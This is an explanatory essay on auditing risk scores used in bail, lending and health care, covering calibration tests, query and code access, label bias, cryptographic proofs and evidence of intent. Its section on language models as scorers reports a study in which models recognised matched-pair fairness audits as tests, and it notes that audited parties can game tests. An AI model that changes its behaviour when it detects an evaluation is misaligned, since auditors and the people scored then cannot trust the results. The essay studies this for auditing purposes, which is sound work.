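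With 20 yes-or-no features, there are about 87,000 ways to define a subgroup using up to four of them. An auditor who tests that many subgroups at the 5% level will get thousands of false alarms. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, the auditor can require each gap to exceed five standard errors instead of the usual two. This takes about six and a half times as many people in each subgroup, a modest increase given the number of subgroups. Even under this standard, the auditor would detect the official's scheme about 95% of the time from the 200 white defendants with many prior arrests.

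Errors are harder to detect in small subgroups. A combination of four conditions may match only a handful of defendants in a county, so few that only an extreme error would show.

Building a multicalibrated score takes more data than checking a finished one, because each correction changes who shares a score and so creates new groups to check. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that if the collection of subgroups may grow as the permitted error ε shrinks, the number of cases needed to build a multicalibrated score grows roughly as 1/ε³, compared with 1/ε² for a score that only has to be calibrated overall. Halving the permitted error therefore takes about eight times as many cases for a multicalibrated score, compared with four times as many for one calibrated overall. If the collection of subgroups is fixed, four times as many cases are enough for a multicalibrated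 score too.

### The Broward refit

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County features more simply, in a model of their own that included each defendant's age, sex, number of prior convictions and COMPAS score for violent crime. The model had an AUC of 0.75 on defendants kept out of the fitting, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. Adding race didn't improve the model's AUC.

This suggests that, with these few features, a ban on using race would have reduced overall accuracy only slightly. But AUC for the whole population doesn't show whether COMPAS lost information about one group in particular, and a small gap can accompany a serious distortion. In the pretrial example, true risks have an AUC of 0.675 across all 2,000 defendants. The careful official who pools 400 white defendants at 25% lowers this by only 3.4 points, to 0.641, yet every high-risk white defendant goes free. COMPAS's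 gap of two points is smaller, but it could still be concentrated in one group and near the threshold.

A more informative test would be to check whether age or prior convictions still predict violent reoffending among defendants of the same race with the same COMPAS score. If they do, the score has lost some of the predictive information in those inputs. Some loss would be unsurprising because COMPAS reports only ten levels, but a much larger loss for white defendants than for Black defendants would be harder to explain by rounding alone.

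### Facts missing from the file

A feature test can find only recorded information. If the official had stopped asking white defendants about prior arrests, instead of ignoring their answers, the file would look like the one from the county with missing records, and the score would equal r(x) for everybody. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado allow for this by dividing the remaining uncertainty again, into a part that would disappear if the maker had all the relevant facts about a person and a part that is chance. An auditor can't separate the two using the file alone.

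The auditor may also have much less data on each person than the score's maker has. The Broward refit used a few facts about each defendant, while the COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. But Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the company behind COMPAS, now called Equivant, says its pretrial risk score uses only six features and that the other answers concern defendants' needs. If so, an auditor would need relatively few columns to reproduce the inputs, but would still want the other answers to check whether the company had left out anything useful.

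Noise is equally hard to find if someone adds it before the data reach the file. In the earlier example, the official kept 40% of the white defendants' risk levels and replaced the others at random, so people listed at 40% reoffended at a rate of 28%. If the original arrest records survive, they will still predict reoffending among people with the same score, and the test will expose the official. If the file has only the altered records, people listed as high-risk score 28% and reoffend at that rate, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. The auditor would have to check a sample of entries against another source, such as court files.

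### Outcomes missing for people in jail

The examples so far assume that the auditor knows who would reoffend if released. In practice, nobody can observe whether people kept in jail would have reoffended, or whether rejected loan applicants would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

The problem can make it much easier to detect a distortion that favours a group than one that harms a group, because the harm may prevent the outcomes that would reveal the error. The official who favours white defendants releases all of them, so their outcomes are available and the test works. The bank that scores by zip code refuses everyone in Northside, including 400 Black applicants with a true risk of only 5%. None of them gets a loan, so there are no repayments to show that the bank was wrong.

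Outcomes can also mislead when a court releases only some people with a given record. Among 200 white defendants with many prior arrests, half might have strong family support that the file doesn't mention. If those with support have a 20% risk of reoffending and the others have a 60% risk, the average is 40%. But if the judge notices the support and releases only those who have it, the auditor sees a reoffending rate of 20%. Defendants with many prior arrests then appear no riskier than those with some, and the gap between them and defendants with few prior arrests shrinks from 30 percentage points to 10.

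Auditors have partial remedies. ProPublica counted reoffending over each person's first two years outside jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider this reasonable, although time in jail may make people more likely to reoffend. They add that human decisions are often inconsistent. If cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release people whom others would detain, researchers can use the lenient judges' cases to see what happens to similar people after release.

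### The wrong target

Features are least helpful when the recorded outcome is not the one that matters. Suppose 30% of people in each of two groups commit a certain crime within two years, but police arrest 60% of offenders in one group and 30% in the other. A perfect predictor of arrest will give the groups average scores of 18% and 9%, a gap due entirely to the difference in policing. It will pass every calibration check, and adding features cannot improve its predictions of arrest. More data would only help a less accurate predictor reproduce the same gap.

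Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. Its size depends on which outcome is being predicted. They cite evidence that the racial make-up of people arrested for violent crime matches what victims report, so arrests for violence may be a better target than arrests for any offence. In lending, the lender usually records the outcome it wants to predict, which is failure to repay.

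The best-known example comes from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial risk score that American health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. The score did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year, on the assumption that patients with high costs had the greatest needs.

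The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs, so the score was close to calibrated for its stated target. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. Among patients at or above the 97th percentile, the threshold for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. The reason was that Black patients' care cost an average of $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

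The researchers estimated that if equally sick patients had the same chance of referral, the share of Black patients among those automatically referred would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. No test of whether the score predicted costs accurately could have revealed this disparity. The researchers found it because they also had a direct measure of health, which they could compare across patients with the same score. When they worked with the manufacturer on a new version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness of Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

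## What does access to the model and its making add?

An auditor with access to the model can find out what score a person would have received if one entry in their file had been different, even if nobody in the data has such a file. Records of how the maker built the model also cover information that the maker discarded before calculating any scores.

### Four levels of access

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) compares what auditors can detect with different kinds of access. In its example, a medical board audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years under a given treatment. The board receives past patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's estimates. In the simulation, a patient with an estimated 70% chance of survival survives with a probability of 70%. The program passes if the board can't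 tell whether the outcomes are real or simulated.

The board may have four levels of access:

- With case files only, it sees each patient's features and outcome, but not the program's estimate.
- With scored files, it also sees the estimate for each of those patients.
- With query access, it can also submit any patient, real or invented, and read the estimate.
- With code access, it can also read the program itself.

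A test T takes a file and an outcome and returns yes or no. If Y is the real outcome and Y′ the simulated one, the program passes when |P(T(x, Y) = yes) − P(T(x, Y′) = yes)| ≤ ε for every test in a chosen collection, where ε is a small margin. At the higher levels, T can also use the program's estimate, queries to the program, or its code.

Case files include defendants' features, which outcome data lack. Even without scores, these files would be enough to expose the official who gave all 1,000 white defendants a score of 20%. Suppose the test checks whether a defendant has many prior arrests and reoffends. Of the 200 white defendants with many prior arrests, 80 actually reoffended, but the simulation would produce only about 40 reoffenders in this group because it would use a rate of 20%.

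Without the scores, however, an auditor can miss errors that cancel out. In the earlier case, the maker scored a random half of the 200 high-risk white defendants at 30% and the other half at 50%. The simulation produces 80 reoffenders, the same number as in reality. An auditor who sees the scores can check the 100 people scored at 50% separately and find that 40 reoffend in reality, compared with 50 in the simulation.

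Dwork and colleagues prove that passing the tests with scored files is essentially equivalent to multicalibration over a closely related collection of subgroups. With only case files, passing is equivalent to a weaker condition, that the average score matches the average outcome in each subgroup. Scored files therefore add no tests beyond the subgroup search that an auditor with features and scores can already run, but query access allows new tests.

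### Why queries can detect more

A fairly simple program can always pass an audit with scored files, however complicated the real outcomes are. Dwork and colleagues show that the program's size needs to grow only in proportion to s/ε², where s is the size of the largest test. Such a program may still be far from the truth. They point out that a maker could therefore learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection would detect.

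Dwork and colleagues also construct programs that can withstand queries, but these can be much larger. They prove, under an assumption about the difficulty of a counting problem involving cliques, that for some outcomes no efficient program can pass. In a network of n people, a k-clique is a group of k people who all know one another.

In the proof, outcomes depend on the number of cliques in a network, which are groups of people who all know one another. The auditor checks the program's counts of larger cliques by asking it to count smaller ones. To count 4-cliques, the auditor asks how many 3-cliques there are among each person's acquaintances. The sum of the answers includes every 4-clique four times, once for each member, so the auditor divides it by four. In a network of five people who all know one another, each person's four acquaintances form four 3-cliques, so there are 5 × 4 / 4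 = 5 4-cliques.

The auditor can check the 3-clique counts directly, use them to check the 4-clique counts, and so on for larger cliques. Each check takes little computation because the program does most of the counting. To pass them all, the program has to get even the largest counts mostly right, which takes far more computation than the checks do. The full proof turns the counts into yes-or-no outcomes and corrects occasional wrong answers.

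An auditor with scored files can't run this check, because the files may not include the smaller networks it needs. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, including the scores that courts use, should have at least query access.

The theorem shows that, for some outcomes, queries catch programs that would pass a check of scored files alone. It doesn't show that this happens with ordinary risk scores, because the outcomes it covers depend on clique counts, and reoffending doesn't.

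### What the clique assumption now rests on

Counting k-cliques by checking every group of k people takes about nᵏ steps. Dwork and colleagues assume that even a randomised algorithm needs at least about n^(αk) steps, for some fixed α above zero.

The usual reason to believe this was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the conjecture with a slightly faster algorithm, and Anthropic also published a refutation. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow notes in his blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the hypothesis had ruled out any clique-finding method whose exponent grows more slowly than k. He adds that the failure of the hypothesis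 doesn't make its consequences false. The clique assumption has therefore lost its main support, but nobody has refuted it.

Clique counting has also become faster. For decades the best method took about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices, currently about 2.37. Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof (2026), in *Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^5.97) time and O(log n) space*, report that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir have reduced this to n^((ω/3 − c)k) for large enough k, where c is a positive constant. This refutes the more precise conjecture that the old exponent was optimal. But the new exponent is still proportional to k, so the assumption made by Dwork and colleagues could still hold with a smaller α.

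Stefan Szeider has proposed the k × k Clique Hypothesis to replace the lost support. People are arranged in a grid of k rows and k columns, and the task is to find a clique with one member from each row. Trying every choice takes about kᵏ steps, and the hypothesis is that no method does fundamentally better. Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that this would again rule out clique-finding methods whose exponent grows more slowly than k. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new clique algorithm does not refute the hypothesis, because it improves only a constant in the exponent on these grids.

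Szeider's hypothesis isn't quite enough for the theorem about auditing, which needs counting cliques to be hard even for randomised methods. The hypothesis covers only deterministic methods for finding a clique. Counting is at least as hard as finding, since a count above zero shows that a clique exists, but the hypothesis would still have to be extended to randomised methods.

Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that doesn't depend on cliques. It assumes only that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that some problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory have no fast randomised solution. The new 3-SAT algorithms don't threaten this assumption, because they are still far from fast in this sense and PSPACE includes problems researchers believe are harder than 3-SAT. This version is weaker in other ways, because its outcomes may take exponential time to generate and the auditor has to detect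 differences that shrink as the files get longer.

The general claim that queries can detect more than scored files is therefore still well supported, but the claim about how much harder it is to withstand queries has weaker support than it had in 2020.

### What queries reveal about a score

Queries have practical advantages that don't depend on either theorem. An auditor of the official's model could submit the record of a defendant with many prior arrests twice, once as Black and once as white, and get scores of 40% and 20%. The auditor doesn't have to find two real defendants with matching records, and if the model is a fixed formula, the comparison has no sampling error.

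Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders with identical tables, in which income always equals the sum of group and payment record. An auditor with query access can still tell the lenders' formulas apart by breaking that pattern, changing an applicant's group from −1 to 1 while keeping income and payment record fixed. The score rises by 2 if the lender adds group to payment record, and stays the same if the lender uses only income. This shows how group enters each formula, but not what causes repayment.

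The auditor could easily catch the bank that scores by zip code in the same way. Changing an applicant's income or credit history wouldn't change the score, but moving the applicant from Southside to Northside would raise it from 8% to 20%.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) turns this idea into a routine audit. For each applicant, the method sets the protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the group with the higher success rate, then scores the applicant again. It flags a decision if the new score falls on the other side of the threshold. This takes two queries per decision.

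Barach tested the method on census records, treating an income above $50,000 as a successful job application. Barach counts applicants as harmed if they were rejected but would have succeeded after the same substitution. Reviewing the 5% of decisions the method ranked highest found 55% of the harmed applicants, compared with 6% for a review based on group membership. This shows that the method efficiently finds decisions that depended on protected attributes, but it does not show that those decisions were inaccurate.

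In the pretrial example, the 200 Black defendants at 40% are scored correctly, and it is white defendants with the same records whose scores need correcting. But if the auditor re-scored those Black defendants as white, their scores would fall to 20%, making the original scores seem 20 points too high, and the method would flag every one of their detentions.

A model can also give matched people different scores and be accurate for both. In the earlier example about drug arrests, the true risk of people without such an arrest was 14% for Black defendants and 19% for white defendants, so an auditor querying an accurate model would find a gap of five percentage points. The auditor can learn from queries that a model uses a feature, but needs outcomes to judge whether using it improves or worsens the scores.

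### How far a limited number of queries goes

Outside auditors rarely have a model's parameters, training data or internal documents, and each query may take time or cost money. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents an audit designed for this situation. The auditor submits cases one at a time and stops once they have enough evidence that the gap between two groups is above or below a permitted limit. The paper applies this method to gaps in approval rates and in true positive rates.

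When the gap was close to the limit, the audits often ran out of queries before reaching an answer, because smaller differences from the limit take more data to detect. Suppose the limit is 10 percentage points and about half of applicants get approved. Using a conventional one-sided test, an auditor needs about 300 people from each group to have an 80% chance of showing that a 20-point gap exceeds the limit. For an 11-point gap, the auditor needs about 31,000 from each group.

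Seeing scores instead of yes-or-no decisions reduced the number of queries needed for some audits of approval rates, but helped less consistently with audits of true positive rates. Both kinds of audit are a poor use of queries for detecting distortion, because they measure a gap between groups that an auditor could calculate from ordinary records of decisions and outcomes. Queries are better used to compare matched people, because all they add to those records is the ability to choose which cases the model scores.

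Code access adds most when a model has many inputs. A score with six features that each take five values has only 15,625 possible combinations, so an auditor could query them all and reconstruct the entire score. Querying every combination of 137 questionnaire answers is impossible, so an auditor might never submit the one that triggers different treatment, but could find the rule by reading the code.

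### What queries miss

The official could move the distortion out of the model. Suppose a clerk's program replaces every white defendant's prior arrests with "unknown" before the file reaches the model. The model gives 40% to anyone with many prior arrests and 20% to anyone whose arrests are unknown, regardless of race, so the court receives a score of 20% for every white defendant. If an auditor submits matched files for Black and white defendants directly to the model, they get the same score every time, and the model's code doesn't mention race.

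Queries also can't show what a model would have done with information it never received. An auditor can't vary a defendant's family support if the model has no input for it. Barach acknowledges that the method detects only the influence of proxies the auditor has listed. In the experiments, correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between groups, but not enough to meet the American four-fifths guideline, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Features that counted as legitimate qualifications were still correlated with the protected attributes.

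Dwork and colleagues make the same point about features in general. Someone's genome identifies them, unless they have an identical twin, but it doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan. A model could therefore pass every test based on genomes and fail once the auditor obtained bank records. They suggest adding the new features to the files and resuming the search for errors from the existing model.

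### Language models as scorers

Some organisations are testing language models for rating job applicants, recommending loans or prioritising patients. Query audits are harder to interpret for these models, because a model's answer can depend on how the auditor words the request and what else the request includes.

An earlier study by Lukk suggested that the format of the question could reverse an audit's verdict. When language models rated requests for charitable aid one at a time, they favoured minority applicants, but when they ranked the same requests side by side, they disadvantaged some minority groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

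They didn't find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had reported. The hiring data were also precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as Lukk's, but the lending and triage data were not, so a penalty that large remains possible there.

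The study did find a problem with the standard matched-pair audit. When the researchers asked the models to rank applications that differed only in the name, the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards, in an open question, what the request had been for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also declared a tie every time when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those requests fairness tests just as often. The experiment can't separate the effect of recognising a test from the effect of seeing otherwise identical applications, so it doesn't show that the models concealed a preference because they recognised the test.

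The researchers therefore also disguised the comparison by mixing applications of different quality. Only 2% of the models' open answers then mentioned a fairness test. In these rankings, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any racial difference the study measured. An auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake this effect for racial bias.

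An auditor can tell whether race changes a particular score from a fixed formula by running two queries that differ only in race. To test a language model, the auditor needs many realistic requests, in the format the organisation uses and with the order of applicants varied. An audited party that knows what a test measures can also game it.

### What records of the procedure settle

Several of the distortions in earlier examples happened before the finished model existed, or in choices that the model's code doesn't explain. Records of the procedure can show them directly:

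| Record | What an auditor can settle | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate features, with the reason for dropping each | Whether the maker had useful information and left it out | White defendants' prior arrests, which the official ignored and the analyst never had |
| Raw inputs before cleaning | Whether somebody blanked, merged or blurred entries before scoring | Random noise in white defendants' risk levels |
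| Target | Whether the score predicts what the user cares about | Cost of care as a substitute for illness |
| Bin cut-offs | Whether the same cut-offs apply to every group | The red and blue groups, whose high categories began at different risks |
| Tests by group | Whether the maker had measured how well the score worked for each group | An AUC of 0.675 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants |

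The list of candidate features is especially useful because the finished model contains no trace of a feature that somebody rejected early on. If the maker also kept the training data, the auditor can restore the feature, fit the model again and see who is affected. Restoring prior arrests would move 200 of the official's white defendants above the detention threshold.

The reasons matter because different motives can produce the same code and the same model. A maker might drop housing stability because it predicts reoffending less well for minorities, because a third of its entries are missing, or because including it would raise the scores of a favoured group. A note from the time of the decision, together with the test results the maker had then, gives the auditor something to check. If the maker wrote that a third of the entries were missing, the auditor can count them in the raw data.

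Records also have gaps. They won't include a feature that nobody considered, and automated methods may discard thousands of features without anyone giving a reason for each. When that happens, the auditor can only examine the rule the software followed and the data it used.

### Are algorithms easier to examine than people?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. An employer who rejects an applicant may lie about the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a different applicant to find out. The people who build an algorithm have to specify what to predict, which inputs to use and which data to train on. An investigator can examine each of these choices and test what would have happened with a different one.

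They distinguish the algorithm that screens applicants from the one that trains it on past data. Much of the human discretion lies in the training stage, so an investigator who sees only the screening algorithm may miss the decisions that mattered. They therefore argue that algorithms are easier to examine than people only if makers keep the training data and records and investigators can see them.

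Secrecy often prevents access to a model and how it was made, as it did with COMPAS. Raw inputs may also contain medical or criminal records that the maker can't freely share. A maker who chooses which queries to answer reveals less than a witness who has to explain a decision under cross-examination. Makers can sometimes keep the model and private records confidential by giving access to a court-appointed expert or an auditor bound by confidentiality, instead of publishing the model.

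Examination also costs money, because makers have to store every version of the data and model, and auditors need time and expertise to reconstruct them. The complete record of a six-feature points system might fit in a short document, while retraining a large language model to test the effect of changing one choice could be far too expensive. Cost is a weak objection to keeping records for the kind of score that most pretrial courts use.

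### Is the disclosed model the one in use?

An audit is useful only if it examines the model that produces the court's scores. A maker could show the auditor an undistorted model while the court receives scores from a distorted one, or update the model after the audit. The simplest check is to take real cases, run their inputs through the disclosed model and compare the results with the scores the court received.

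Checking whether the disclosed model is the one in use can take very few cases. If the official disclosed an honest model but used the distorted one, the scores of 600 of the 2,000 defendants would differ. A random sample of ten defendants would include at least one of those 600 about 97% of the time. If only 1% of scores differed, the auditor would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of finding one. The auditor also has to get the scores from the court, because a maker who supplied both the model and the scores could make them match.

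*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a stronger guarantee called procedural regularity, which means that the decision-maker fixed the rules in advance and applied the same rules to everyone. The paper proposes proving this with two cryptographic tools, so that the maker doesn't have to reveal the model to the public.

The maker first publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the model and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the model from the code, and the maker can't later substitute a different model that matches it. For each person, the maker then supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows, without revealing how the model works, that the committed model produced the person's score from their inputs. A defendant could verify the proof, and an auditor could inspect the committed model in confidence.

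Proofs for small models are fairly quick to produce. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2020) took 250 seconds to prove how accurate a decision tree with 1,029 nodes was on 5,000 cases, or about a twentieth of a second per case. Proofs for language models take much longer. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had produced a single output. At that rate, proofs for 2,000 defendants would take about three weeks on one machine.

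Such proofs show which model produced a score, but not whether the score is accurate. The official could commit to the distorted model and truthfully prove that it was applied to everyone. If the clerk's program had already replaced white defendants' arrests with "unknown", the proofs would confirm that the model had processed the altered entries correctly. An auditor would still have to compare the committed inputs with the original arrest records.

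## What would show that a disparity was deliberate?

An auditor who compares the original arrest records with the model's inputs may discover that the clerk's program replaced white defendants' prior arrests with "unknown". Somebody might have written the program to keep white defendants out of jail. Or the county might have changed its software, and the new program couldn't read the file that held most white defendants' arrests. Either way, the court would receive the same scores and release the same people.

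To prove deliberate distortion, the auditor has to show that the score lost information, that the loss harmed a group without good reason, and that somebody intended the harm. The auditor can establish the loss from the features. The auditor can show the harm by scoring everyone again with full records, because 200 white defendants as risky as the Black defendants in jail would then cross the court's threshold. Neither step shows intent. For that, the auditor needs evidence of what the makers knew, what else they could have done, and why they didn't do it.

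Sometimes arithmetic is enough to check whether a loss had a good reason. The bank that scores applicants by zip code might say it does so because credit checks cost money. Suppose it earns $1,500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $8,500 on a default, so it breaks even at a 15% risk of default. It expects to make $1,000 on an applicant with a 5% risk and to lose $2,000 on one with a 35% risk. Lending to everyone in Southside and nobody in Northside makes $700,000. Lending to the 1,400 applicants with a 5% risk, wherever they live, would make $1.4 million. The difference is $350 for each of the 2,000 applicants, so cost is a good reason only if a credit check costs more than that.

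Employers face a similar choice, as Barocas and Selbst (2015) explain in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, prepared for the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer can learn something about an applicant from their university's reputation at no cost, while a closer assessment is expensive. Members of some protected groups graduate from prestigious universities at lower rates, so employers who rely on reputation overlook more of the qualified people in those groups.

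The size of a disparity is weak evidence of intent. Mayson argues in *Bias In, Bias Out* that any prediction projects past patterns into the future, so an accurate prediction of arrests will reproduce past differences in arrest rates, whatever its maker intends.

### How much intent matters

Economists and courts define discrimination differently. In statistical discrimination, a decision-maker uses group membership to pursue an unprejudiced goal, as when a car insurer charges men more because they have more accidents. The zip-code bank gives up profit, so it practises taste-based discrimination instead. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Gary Becker, who introduced this second concept in 1957, also applied it to employers who turn away good minority applicants out of ignorance of their ability rather than prejudice. Some later economists have reserved the term for intentional acts.

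Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the equal protection clause of the US Constitution prohibits government officials from acting with a "discriminatory purpose". Courts also scrutinise a government's reasons more strictly if it explicitly bases decisions on race.

Disparate-impact law does not consider motive. In the leading case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employer had required a high school diploma for promotion since 1955, which made most Black employees ineligible. The Supreme Court found that a diploma had little to do with job performance and held the requirement illegal, whatever the company's reasons for it. If doing the job well had required a diploma, the same disparity would have been legal.

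Disparate-impact claims come mainly from statutes on subjects such as employment and housing, so they would not normally reach a bail hearing. Applying all three tests to the pretrial example still shows where they differ:

| Test | Official who ignored white defendants' arrests | Designer whose program failed to load them | Analyst who never had them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-based discrimination, as Becker defined it | Yes | Yes, because ignorance counts | No, because the file supports no better decision |
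| Equal protection | Yes, if someone can prove the purpose | No | No |
| Disparate impact | Yes | Yes, because the records were available | No, unless the county could reasonably have obtained the records |

Only equal protection separates the official from the careless designer.

### Masking

Barocas and Selbst use the term masking for using data mining to hide discriminatory intent. An employer could search its data for features that look harmless but closely track race, then base hiring on those. They told the commission that this fear was technically well founded but less urgent than unintentional discrimination, which they expected to be far more common. They reasoned that employment discrimination is already hard to prove, so a prejudiced employer would gain little from such a complex and costly method. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) argues that eliminating prejudice would not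 be enough to solve the problem of disparate impact.

Their reasoning is persuasive for elaborate schemes, but distorting a risk score can be simple. The official only has to leave out one column for one group, which also saves the bank the price of a credit check. People have also masked intent without data mining. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the literacy tests that American officials used until the 1960s, which did not refer to race but kept African Americans from voting.

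No one knows how common masking is. Barocas and Selbst made an argument about incentives but did not count cases, and successful masking would be hard to detect. The incentives also depend on the law, because hiding a motive helps a lender a great deal if a court requires proof of intent, but not at all if the court judges only the effect of the lender's score.

### Prejudice or a mistaken belief

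People may treat two groups differently because they have mistaken beliefs about one of them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) proves that it can be impossible to distinguish such mistakes from prejudice by looking only at decisions.

Suppose a Black applicant and a white applicant have the same financial record, and 85% of people with that record repay, whichever group they belong to. Three loan officers all believe that the white applicant has an 85% chance of repaying, and all require at least 80% from white applicants. They differ in how they judge the Black applicant:

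| Loan officer | Believed chance that the Black applicant repays | Minimum required of Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced | 85% | 90% |
| Mistaken | 75% | 80% |
| Partly both | 82% | 85% |

Each officer approves the white applicant and refuses the Black one. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for all the combinations of beliefs and preferences that produce the same degree of discrimination. By sending in matched applications, researchers can estimate which curve an officer is on, but not where on it.

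Outcome data help only a little. If a researcher learns that both groups have an 85% repayment rate, that rules out an officer who has accurate beliefs and holds everyone to the same standard, but none of the three officers in the table. A researcher who assumes that the officers' beliefs are accurate will conclude that all three are prejudiced.

The same assumption can also make a prejudiced officer look unbiased. Suppose only 78% of Black applicants with this record repay. An officer who refuses them appears to be applying the 80% standard correctly. But if the officer believes that 85% repay and requires 90%, the refusal is due to prejudice, even though the 80% standard and accurate beliefs would have led to the same decision.

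Economists have mostly ignored this problem. Bohren and colleagues reviewed research on discrimination published in ten journals from 1990 to 2018. About 62% of the papers discussed whether preferences or beliefs caused the discrimination, but fewer than 7% allowed for inaccurate beliefs in their analysis.

They also ran a hiring experiment. Some participants answered a set of questions as "workers". Others, as "employers", saw 20 worker profiles listing age, gender, country and other details, and named the highest wage they would pay each worker. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly, so a low offer could reflect dislike or a low estimate of the worker's performance. The experiment confirmed that researchers who ignore mistaken beliefs will misclassify the effects of those beliefs as prejudice.

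Bohren and colleagues propose three ways to separate the explanations. Researchers can ask evaluators what they believe. They can supply more evidence of the same kind about each person, such as more reviews of past work, so that beliefs about the group matter less and any remaining gap reflects preferences. They can also give evaluators accurate information about the groups, which helps show whether a false belief came from ignorance or from a wish to believe it.

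Auditors can adapt these methods to the people who make a score. A designer who left out white defendants' arrests might have sincerely believed that those arrests didn't predict reoffending. That explanation fails if the designer had already seen a test in which 10% of white defendants with few prior arrests reoffended, compared with 40% of those with many. If no such test exists, the auditor can run one, show the designer any similar gap, and see whether the designer corrects the score. A refusal would be suspicious, although a contract or the cost of replacing the software might explain a delay.

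### What the maker's choices can reveal

An omission is most suspicious when the maker knew a feature was predictive and dropped it for one group only. Makers can also have innocent reasons to drop a feature. Barocas and Selbst describe a company, Evolv, which found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of whether an employee would quit, but excluded it because where people live is related to race. Xiang reports in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* that fear of liability also discourages companies from using data on protected groups, even to measure bias.

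Neither reason explains why a maker would drop a feature for white defendants and keep it for Black defendants. The program would have to use race to do this, which a cautious lawyer would advise against. A better innocent explanation is that the groups' data differ, perhaps because one group's records are incomplete or come from another agency. An auditor can check this in the raw files. If white defendants' arrest records are as complete and predictive as Black defendants' records, the maker needs another explanation.

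The timing of a change can also suggest that a disparity was deliberate, especially if the maker had just seen results by group. Suppose version 1 of the official's score would have detained 200 defendants from each group, the official received a report saying so, and version 2 detained no white defendants. The timing suggests that the official was aiming for that result. But responsible makers also test their scores by group and then revise them. They may be fixing an error that the test revealed, or blurring one group's scores to equalise error rates, as Pleiss and colleagues did. The auditor should ask what problem the change was supposed to solve and whether it did. If the maker says that white defendants' arrests contained duplicates, deleting the duplicates would have solved the problem without ignoring the arrests altogether.

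Internal messages can be the most direct evidence. A message asking a programmer to "get the white numbers down" would be hard to explain innocently if the programmer then removed white defendants' arrests. It would be weaker evidence if a test had just shown that the score overstated white defendants' risk, or if the writer had no influence over the model. A lack of incriminating messages is weak evidence of innocence, because people who want to hide a motive have reason not to write it down.

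How much this evidence proves depends on how often it would turn up in innocent cases. Suppose an investigator starts with a 1% chance that a maker acted deliberately, and finds a kind of evidence that turns up in 90% of deliberate cases and 10% of innocent ones. The chance rises to only 8%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 45%, and a third to 88%. An ordinary civil case requires the claim to be more likely than not, so the investigator in this example would need all three pieces.

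The pieces of evidence are often not independent. A well-meant attempt to equalise error rates could explain a dropped feature, a sudden revision and a message about the groups' results, so all three together may be little stronger as evidence of deliberate distortion than one alone.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

Another sign of intent is that the maker found an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity and rejected it. Such a model is called a less discriminatory alternative, and it matters in disparate-impact cases even when nobody alleges intent. As Barocas and Selbst describe employment cases, the claimant first shows that a practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice serves a business need. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would have met that need.

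A distorted score can pass the stage where an employer has to justify it. Barocas and Selbst explain that a model has to be related to job performance but need not be perfect, and that a statistically significant correlation can be enough. The zip-code bank could easily show the equivalent for lending, because applicants from Northside default more often than those from Southside, which makes its score a valid predictor. The case against the bank depends on the alternative score, which someone has to build from applicants' incomes and credit histories. With that score, the bank would refuse about half as many Black applicants and make more money.

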